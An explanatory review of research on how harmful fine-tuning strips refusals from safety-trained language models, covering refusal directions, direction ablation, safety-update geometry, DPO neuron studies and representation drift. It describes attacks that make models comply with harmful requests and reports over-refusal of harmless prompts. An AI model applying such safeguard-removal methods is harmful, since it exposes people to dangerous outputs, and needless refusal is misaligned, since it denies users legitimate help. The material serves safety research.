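# What harmful fine-tuning reverses inside safety-trained language models

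## What are safety training and harmful fine-tuning?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware or for help with a fraud. Harmful fine-tuning is later training that teaches or rewards compliance with those requests. A very small amount can make a safety-trained model answer most of what it used to refuse, and the model usually still writes, reasons and codes about as well as before. Researchers have known this since 2023, but they agree much less about what the extra training does inside the model. It might remove what safety training built, damage it as a side effect, or leave it in place but stop it from affecting the model's answers.

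### From pretrained model to aligned model

Developers usually build a model in the order described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The resulting pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but it tends to continue a text where a user would want an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Examples of instructions with good responses teach it to follow instructions, and safety training, which developers often mix into the same runs, teaches it when to refuse. The result is the aligned model, which becomes the attacked model after harmful fine-tuning.

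Safety training takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written refusals. Given a harmful request $u$ and a refusal $a$, training lowers the loss $-\log p(a \mid u)$, which makes that refusal more probable. Preference training teaches the model to favour one answer over another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers and, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes, needs no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers by a rule. Developers mostly use it for mathematics and code, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) applies it to safety, with a rule that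 checks whether the response is harmful.

Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of making the model unable to produce the dangerous material, whether or not it would refuse. RepNoise, a related method, adds noise to the model's internal representations. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) describes this as making the information an attacker needs harder to recover. Adversarial training trains the model to keep refusing under attack. For example, latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's hidden activations during training, while TAR simulates the fine-tuning that an attacker would carry out.

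### What a few harmful examples do

The simplest form of harmful fine-tuning minimises the same loss as supervised safety training, but the target response to a harmful request is now a compliant one. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how few examples it takes to make a safety-trained model comply. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo initially received a score of 5, the most harmful, on 1.8% of the instructions. After training on ten harmful examples, it received a 5 on 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalised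 rather than memorised a few bad answers.

Harmless data also did some damage. One pass through Alpaca, a common instruction-following dataset, raised the top-score rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2, though ten harmful examples did far more. However, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, report that training a safety-tuned Llama-2 7B on sentiment labels alone hardly changed its harmfulness, while training on harmful data steadily increased it. When they mixed growing proportions of harmful examples into the sentiment data, the model's accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a company that checks only whether its customer's task still works would not notice the problem.

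Models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning in much the same way. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on ten synthetic harmful examples each. On three standard sets of harmful prompts, the attack success rate (the share of prompts on which the model complies) was between 0.68 and 0.75. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with downloadable weights. They tuned each attack to do the most harm without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth of that score. Every model, including five with special defences, ended above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. That figure covers attacks on the models' activations as well as fine-tuning, so it describes tampering in general.

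### Inside a transformer

Explaining this loss means looking at the parts of the network that changed. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers study. Each token position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and leaving out some scaling steps, the layer computes

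$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. It consists of several parallel attention heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term works on one position at a time. Each of its units, called MLP neurons, responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own vector to the stream. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

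A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The network uses them to compute its activations, including the residual stream, afresh for each prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt then produces different activations.

### The refusal direction

The best-known finding about how refusal works inside a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the end of the user's message, where the model is about to begin its reply. At a given layer and position, let $\mu$ be the mean vector over the harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate refusal direction is the difference

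$$r = \mu - \nu.$$

They computed this at every layer and, for each model, kept the vector $r$ that best controlled refusal with the least effect on anything else. To remove $r$, they subtracted from each residual-stream vector its component along $r$. To add it, they added $r$ to the stream at the layer it came from.

Both interventions worked in all 13 open chat models the team tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly complied after the team removed the direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Permanently removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by a point or more in the largest model of each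 family. Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference training, and the team found the direction in both groups.

An aligned model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so a difference of means could capture the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mix of the two. *HARC* (2026) separates them by taking a harmfulness direction from the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens just after it. It finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar structure in other model families. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it.

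Researchers also dispute whether one direction is enough. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones spanned by up to five perpendicular vectors, where every positive combination of the vectors also controls refusal. Higher-dimensional cones remained more effective in the larger Qwen 2.5 models than in the smaller ones, perhaps because a wider residual stream has more room for separate directions. Removing one direction may still weaken a perpendicular one a few layers later, so they added a stricter test, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed.

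*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports the clearest failure of the one-direction account. Removing the difference-of-means vector brought attack success to 80% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 but only 7% in the 8-billion version. Removing five directions, found by a different method, brought it to 73% in the 8-billion version but only 19% in the 14-billion version. Winninger stresses that the scores depend on which model does the judging. They also come almost entirely from one model family. Size alone cannot explain the failure, because removing a single direction had worked on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen of an earlier generation. Qwen 3 models reason at length before they answer, which may matter as much as size.

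Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these findings in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, from safety refusals to replies that a question is incomplete. The directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model still turned down roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A single direction is therefore enough to induce refusal but doesn't capture everything that produces it. A study that tracks only one direction during an attack could miss part of the damage, or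 part of what survives.

### How researchers look inside

The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier of the form $w^\top x + b$ that researchers train on a model's activations to tell two classes apart, here harmful and harmless prompts. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information needed to distinguish the classes, in a form that is easy to read out, but the model may not use it.

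The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, converting it into token scores. These scores give a rough picture of what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a margin by subtracting the highest score among typical compliance tokens from the highest score among typical refusal tokens. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead at that layer.

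Unlike either of these tools, activation patching shows cause and effect. The researcher runs the same prompt through two models, such as the aligned model and the attacked one, copies the activation at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the attacked model now refuses, the copied activation supplied what it was missing.

For a broader comparison there is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two models arrange the same set of prompts in the same way at a given layer. With the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per prompt and each column shifted to mean zero, the linear version is

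$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and overall scale. The directions along which prompts vary most dominate the score, so two models can look almost identical by CKA and still differ along the one direction that decides whether they refuse.

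### Three explanations

Targeted reversal is the view that harmful fine-tuning specifically cancels what safety training added. This is plausible because safety training raises the probability that a model refuses a harmful prompt, and harmful fine-tuning lowers it. If the view is right, the attack should change the weights in the opposite direction to the safety update (the weights after safety training minus the weights before) and in the same layers. The attacked model should then treat harmful prompts much as the pretrained model did, while keeping its other skills. Asif and Amiri come closest to this view. As their models trained on ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated the refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves rotated. They conclude that generic forgetting alone does not explain the loss of safety. But directions also rotate when training shifts all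 of them at once, so this rotation supports targeted reversal only if the refusal directions moved more than unrelated ones.

Catastrophic forgetting is an old term for a general weakness of neural networks, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task relied on. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats it as a particular risk when developers adapt one model to several tasks in turn, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies the term to the safety that models lose through training on harmless data. Qi and colleagues had already suggested it as an explanation for their Alpaca results, along with a possible conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If this explanation is right, other recently learned abilities should fade along with safety, harmless data should do as much damage as harmful data if it moves the weights as far,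 and the change in the weights should have no special relation to the safety update. Attacked models still get good task scores, which is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. A defender could reply that the model learned refusal most shallowly and so loses it first.

According to the third explanation, override, the safety mechanism is still there but no longer controls the output. This explanation relies on a point made in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), that a model can stop refusing without losing the information that a request is harmful. Guo and colleagues argue that override occurs after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Using the logit lens, they found that the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. Because their examples were harmless, their data cannot settle whether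 harmful fine-tuning works the same way. If it does, probes should still detect harm in the attacked model, a refusal signal should be visible partway through the layers, and a small repair should restore refusals.

Override and reversal share some predictions. If a probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after an attack, that result is equally consistent with both explanations if the pretrained model could already make the separation, and Guo and colleagues think it could. Quick repair doesn't distinguish them either, because a small change that has been cancelled is also quick to restore. Telling them apart requires evidence about whether any of the connection that safety training added, from recognising harm to refusing, is still there once the model has begun to comply.

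## What does safety training change inside the model?

An attack can cancel, overwrite or override only the changes that safety training made to a model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) identified these changes in detail in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using a toy language in which they defined what counted as unsafe. They gave small transformers three kinds of safety training in this language, then checked some of their findings on Meta's Llama models.

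### A toy language with unsafe requests

Most requests, on their account, combine an operation with an object, and whether a request is dangerous depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle is harmless and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. A prompt in the toy language therefore starts with two task tokens, each standing for a function that replaces every symbol with another, followed by 15 to 25 text tokens generated by a formal grammar. The correct answer is that text with both functions applied. Text from one branch of the grammar is safe with eight of the functions and unsafe with two, while text from the other branch is safe with two and unsafe with eight, so no single token is enough to identify a prompt as unsafe.

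The models had about three million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 192 numbers. The team first taught them the grammar and the functions, which produced models that followed every instruction. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe prompts with a "null" token, the toy version of a refusal, while still answering the safe ones. Write $\ell(y)$ for the loss on an answer $y$, $y^p$ for the preferred answer and $y^l$ for the less preferred one. Supervised safety training minimises $\ell(y^p)$. Unlearning, in the version the team used, minimises

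$$\ell(y^p) - \gamma\,\ell(y^l),$$

which also makes the compliant answer to an unsafe prompt less probable. DPO uses the same pair of answers but measures both losses relative to the model before safety training.

All three methods were at least 98.6% accurate on ordinary safe prompts and at least 99.6% accurate on ordinary unsafe ones. They differed when a prompt mixed a safe task with an unsafe one. At the higher of two learning rates, the supervised model followed these mixed instructions 88.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% for DPO and 27.1% for unlearning.

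### The safety update

To find out what had changed, Jain and colleagues concentrated on the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. This matrix turns a vector of 192 numbers into one of 768. If $W_{IT}$ is the matrix after instruction training and $W_{ST}$ the same matrix after safety training, the safety update is

$$\Delta W = W_{ST} - W_{IT}.$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces, shows what the update does to an incoming vector $a$:

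$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i.$$

Each term measures how much of $a$ lies along an input direction $v_i$, multiplies that by a strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along an output direction $u_i$. The input directions determine which prompts the update affects, and the output directions determine how it affects them.

The column space of $W_{IT}$ is the set of all outputs that the original matrix can produce. Because the matrix takes only 192 inputs, this space has at most 192 dimensions, leaving at least 576 of the 768 output dimensions that $W_{IT}$ can never reach. The team measured the angle between each $u_i$ and the column space and found that the update writes mostly outside it. This result alone is unremarkable, since even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside. But when a model received further ordinary instruction training instead,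 its update lay outside the column space to a much smaller extent. A plausible reason for the difference is that no prompt previously produced a signal in the unreachable dimensions, so later layers can tie refusal to a new signal there without disturbing anything else.

On the input side, the products $\sigma_i v_i^\top a$ were large for unsafe prompts along a few directions and close to zero for safe prompts. The training data partly explain this, because they include safe prompts with their usual answers, and an update that changed those answers would raise the loss. The contrast was sharper after DPO than after supervised training, and sharper at the higher learning rate.

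These two properties split the prompts into two clusters. Unsafe prompts acquire a component that the original weights could not have produced, while safe prompts stay roughly where they were. To measure the separation, the team took the distance from each prompt's activation to the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance to the average safe one. The result is positive for prompts closer to the safe average and negative for those closer to the unsafe average. The gap between the clusters was widest in the deeper layers, and wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training.

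The unsafe cluster also changed shape. In the last layer of the DPO model, the largest singular value of its covariance matrix made up about 62% of the total spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster, so unsafe prompts now differed from one another mainly along a single direction. This is reminiscent of the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, although they measured the difference between the averages of two groups rather than the spread within one.

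### A two-dimensional example

The mechanism fits into two dimensions. Let

$$W_{IT} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original matrix $W_{IT}$ keeps the first coordinate and discards the second, so all its outputs lie on the horizontal axis. The update depends only on the second coordinate, and its outputs all lie on the vertical axis.

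Now give the model an unsafe input $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a safe input $(1, 0)$. Before safety training the unsafe input maps to $(0.6, 0)$ and the safe one to $(1, 0)$. The two outputs lie on the same line, 0.4 apart. After safety training the matrix is $W_{IT} + \Delta W$, and the unsafe input maps to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The safe input still maps to $(1, 0)$, because it has no second coordinate for the update to read. The outputs are now about 0.89 apart, and a later layer can trigger a refusal whenever the second coordinate is large. Subtracting $\Delta W$ sends the unsafe input back to $(0.6, 0)$ and leaves the safe one alone, which restores the old behaviour exactly. (The example simplifies in one respect. A real matrix that turns 192 numbers into 768 need not discard any of its input, and the unused room is all on the output side.)

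Jain and colleagues ran the full-sized version of this experiment. They replaced the original weights with

$$W_{IT} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

and tried ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5. In the example the unsafe output would be $(0.6, 0.8\alpha)$, sliding up the vertical axis as $\alpha$ grows. In the trained models, too, the clusters moved steadily apart. Going past 1 made the supervised model more resistant to disguised prompts at little cost on safe ones, as if supervised training had gone in a useful direction and stopped too soon. DPO and unlearning showed no such gain.

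The result at $\alpha = 0$ is uninformative because those are just the old weights. Between the end points, safety weakens gradually, so moving even partway back toward the old weights would do some damage. This doesn't show whether harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in that direction.

### Evidence from larger models

For the Llama check, Jain and colleagues wrote short safe and unsafe instructions that each paired an operation with an object. The two kinds formed separate clusters in Llama-2 7B Chat but not in the pretrained Llama-2 7B, and the clusters moved apart as the team scaled up the difference between the two models' weights. That difference also lay largely outside the pretrained weights' column space. But Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the team had to subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's. The resulting $\Delta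 W$ therefore includes the effects of instruction training as well as safety training.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, avoided that problem by doing the safety training themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, once with supervised training and once with DPO. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it. A few directions accounted for most of the shift, and in the later layers the strongest one predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker directions responded to particular features of jailbreak prompts, such as a hypothetical story or a role for the model to play. So the dominant direction does appear in a model of ordinary size, alongside weaker ones. Since the model could already refuse before this training, the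 experiment shows what additional safety training changes and is weaker evidence about how refusal first arises.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) reports that the direction representing truthfulness is nearly the same in a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The refusal direction differs between the two, and the pretrained model's refusal direction has limited effect when transferred to the post-trained model. Post-training evidently does more than strengthen a refusal signal that was already there.

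How separate the update is from the rest of the model depends partly on how developers train it. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to compare full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. They measured the overlap between the main input directions of the update and those of the original weights, where 0 means perpendicular. Refusal training with LoRA typically gave overlaps below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gave more than 0.4. The higher figure doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues, who compared output directions, but it suggests that not every safety update is separate. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone also changed how Llama handled safe prompts, cutting its score on a general knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3, partly because it began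 refusing harmless questions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, a study of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest output directions of the alignment update and kept only the part of later fine-tuning that lay along them. Both harmful training and training in mathematics had more effect along these directions than along random ones. The result was the same for an update from safety data alone. Directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training, so these look like directions in which a model is sensitive to change of any kind.

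The two findings can both be right. An update may respond mainly to unsafe prompts, as in the toy models, and still write along directions that the network uses for other purposes. But the separation in the 2×2 example is probably cleaner than it would be in a large model. The toy setting favours clean separation because safety there means producing one fixed token.

### What DPO does to individual neurons

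The picture so far is geometric. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the change in individual MLP neurons. They used GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, and trained it with DPO to stop producing toxic text such as insults and obscenities. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

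Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. The team trained a probe to recognise toxic text and picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Several of them clearly promoted swear words.

DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons themselves. Throughout the network, cosine similarities between the weights before and after training exceeded 0.99. Small changes in earlier layers added up to shift the toxic neurons' input, the residual stream, away from the regions where those neurons activate. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than erased it.

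*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, found that account incomplete. They gave the 256 most toxic neurons in the pretrained model their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. If DPO worked only by quieting toxic neurons, this patch should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO does. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

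Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts in neurons across the network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. Neurons that pointed towards toxicity became less active, and those that pointed away became more active. Patching all four groups lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO reached. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral, the patch reduced toxicity more than DPO did. These results are partly expected, because the groups include only neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity and leave out the 42 to 48% that shifted the other way. The results are good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are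 natural units. When the team allowed toxicity to have several directions in GPT-2, many neurons no longer fitted neatly into a group.

A change spread across thousands of neurons can still produce a concentrated change in activations, since each neuron can add a little along the same direction. The weights that promote toxic text also remain after DPO, so the part of the original account that matters most for reversal still holds. However, avoiding obscenities is a different task from refusing a harmful request, and none of the four models in the correction started as a chat model.

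### From prompt attacks to fine-tuning attacks

Jain and colleagues tested their account against jailbreaks, which change the prompt but leave the weights, including the safety update $\Delta W$, unchanged. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe prompts, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. In the 2×2 example, a disguised unsafe input might be $(0.98, 0.2)$. The safety-trained matrix leaves this input unchanged, and the result is so close to the safe output $(1, 0)$ that a later layer would treat it as safe.

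They did not test harmful fine-tuning, so the claim that it reverses $\Delta W$ is an inference from their work and needs separate evidence. In the toy model, fine-tuning could restore compliance by subtracting $\Delta W$, but it could also do so by making a later layer stop responding to the second coordinate, or by making earlier layers stop producing it for unsafe prompts. Only subtracting $\Delta W$ reverses the safety update in this matrix, and even that would return the model to its instruction-following state, not its pretrained one. The example also doesn't account for safety training that also changes how a model organises harmful generation, or for refusal circuits that differ with the training method.

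In GPT-2 medium, toxic behaviour has returned without a reversal of the safety update. After DPO, Lee and colleagues amplified the key vectors of seven toxic neurons so that more inputs would activate them. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, even though all of DPO's changes to the other weights were still in place. They made this edit by hand, and fine-tuning may work differently, but the result shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer that an attack has undone the safety update.

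## How far do the representations of harmful prompts move?

The simplest way to look for an attack's effects inside a model is to run the same prompts through it before and after fine-tuning and measure how far their hidden vectors move. This distance, called representation drift, grows with the share of harmful training data. But the direction of the movement matters more than its size, because a small movement can stop the model from refusing while a large one can leave refusal unchanged.

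### Measuring the distance

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, measured drift in Llama-2 7B. They first gave the pretrained model supervised safety training. Then they fine-tuned it on a sentiment task, mixing in a varying share of harmful examples. Taking the safety-training data again, they recorded the output $h$ of each attention layer in both versions of the model and computed the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance:

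$$\lVert h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert_2.$$

Drift increased with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The proportion of unsafe answers to 500 unseen harmful instructions also rose, from 48.6% with no harmful examples to 60.0% when a fifth of the examples were harmful. The range is narrow because the safety training was weak to begin with.

The team ran the same experiment on the pretrained model, which had no safety training. Its vectors moved less than the safety-trained model's, but it became harmful faster, with unsafe answers rising from 34.2% to 79.2%.

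Huang and colleagues explain drift with a short derivation. Suppose a module multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds a change $\tilde{W}$. The new output is

$$(W + \tilde{W})x = Wx + \tilde{W}x,$$

so the drift is $\tilde{W}x$. This treats the input as fixed. In deeper layers the input has already shifted by some amount $\delta$ because of changes further down, and the total becomes $\tilde{W}x + W\delta + \tilde{W}\delta$. Small weight changes can therefore add up to a large movement, as Lee and colleagues found with DPO.

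The algebra holds for any fine-tuning, harmful or not. It explains why vectors move but not why the model stops refusing. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the model stops refusing because a vector that has moved far enough may no longer carry the right information about the prompt, though elsewhere in the paper they state this as a finding. In their training runs, drift began to climb at around step 1,000, roughly when the loss on the safety data began to rise. That timing fits the conjecture, but it would look the same if $\tilde{W}$ caused the drift and the rise in loss separately.

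### Two moves of the same length

A two-dimensional example shows why the distance a representation moves is a poor predictor of whether the model still refuses. Let the refusal direction be $(1, 0)$, so that a vector's first coordinate is its refusal component, and suppose the model refuses whenever that component is above 2. A harmful prompt's representation starts at $(3, 0)$. Fine-tuning could move it a distance of 2 to $(3, 2)$, where its refusal component is still 3 and the model still refuses. Fine-tuning could also move it the same distance to $(1, 0)$, where the component is only 1 and the model complies.

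Angles can be just as misleading. The first move turns the vector by about 34° and leaves refusal intact, while the second ends refusal without changing the vector's direction. Knowing both the refusal component and the vector's total length helps, because transformer layers rescale their inputs before processing them.

### The harmfulness direction turns

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54.4° in five models that can write code after training on 300 harmful examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, it turned by 72°. The probability that a model would open its reply with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

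Although this is the harmfulness direction, not the refusal direction, probes suggest that the models still recognised harm. The team trained a new probe on each version of three models and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the late layers of the attacked models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, even though these models complied with about 97 to 98% of the requests in a cybersecurity test.

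That is evidence against the conjecture that drifted vectors lose information about the prompt. The information was still there, but along a different direction. A later layer that still read along the old direction would pick up only $\cos 54.4° \approx 0.58$ of the signal, perhaps too little to trigger a refusal. This is speculative, because fine-tuning also changes the later layers, and a newly trained probe does not measure how well the old readout still works.

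Measurements at the end of the prompt also miss failures that occur later, during the reply. In one coding model trained on harmful cybersecurity data, 32 of 110 test requests had an initial refusal probability above 0.9. In 22 of those 32, the reply began as a refusal and then turned harmful.

### Losing the refusal component

Asif and Amiri come closer to the quantity in the two-dimensional example. They extract several perpendicular refusal directions from the aligned model and make them the columns of a matrix $B_0$. For a harmful prompt with hidden vector $h$, they compute

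$$\text{magnitude} = \lVert B_0^\top h \rVert, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B_0^\top h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

(They define alignment as a cosine, which simplifies to this ratio.) Both measures fell during the ten-example attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The detailed figures come from a 1,000-step run using a method that freezes the weights and learns small edits to the hidden vectors. Magnitude fell by 32%, alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and attack success rose from 0.07 to 0.41. Dividing magnitude by alignment gives the vectors' total length, which changed by only about 2%. The vectors therefore combined the two moves in the example, losing part of their refusal component and gaining length in other directions.

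The refusal directions themselves also moved. Asif and Amiri extracted a new set $B_t$ during training and scored its departure from the old one as

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The score is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if the spaces are perpendicular. It reached 0.31. Harmful prompts also came to rely on the old directions less evenly. In the aligned model, four directions carried almost equal shares, from 0.24 to 0.26. Afterwards the first carried 0.46 and the fourth only 0.14. Asif and Amiri call this cone distortion and argue that it makes refusal brittle, though the shares themselves show concentration rather than brittleness.

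Their interference score is their most useful measurement for the dispute over targeted reversal. It measures how much of the change that a training step would make to a harmful prompt's vector lies along the refusal directions. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.46. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random change would have about 0.03 of its length along four given directions, so the concentration seems very unlikely to be accidental.

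The starting alignment of 0.91 complicates this reading because it means the refusal directions already accounted for more than 80% of the squared length of a typical harmful prompt's vector before any fine-tuning. Such directions probably carry much besides refusal. Training may concentrate on them because most of the model's activity is there, which would resemble the general sensitivity that Ponkshe and colleagues found in weight space.

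### Does staying close to the old direction keep a model safe?

A measure tied to the aligned model's directions can also miss cases where the model still refuses, but through a different direction. *HARC* allows for this during training by re-extracting the harmfulness and refusal directions at intervals, because it found that directions taken from the starting model gradually go out of date.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* tests this directly in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained each model on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples (replay), training the model on written answers to these examples, on the original model's logits for them (distillation), or on both. Afterwards they extracted a new refusal direction, compared it with the old one, and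 removed it to see how many refusals disappeared. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Cosine similarity to old refusal direction | Attack success | Refusals lost when new direction is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None (original) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| | Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| | Tasks and written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| | Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
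| | Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| | Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| | Tasks and written answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| | Tasks and distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| | Tasks and both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

On Mistral, the refusal direction turned about equally far with task training alone and with written answers, but the first model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. Distillation preserved the old direction almost exactly, but it also preserved most of the original model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. Similarity to the old direction therefore measures how much the model has changed, which is useful only if the original was safe.

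The 1.0% partly reflects indiscriminate refusal. The same model refused 66.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0% originally. Even so, the old direction is a poor measure of compliance.

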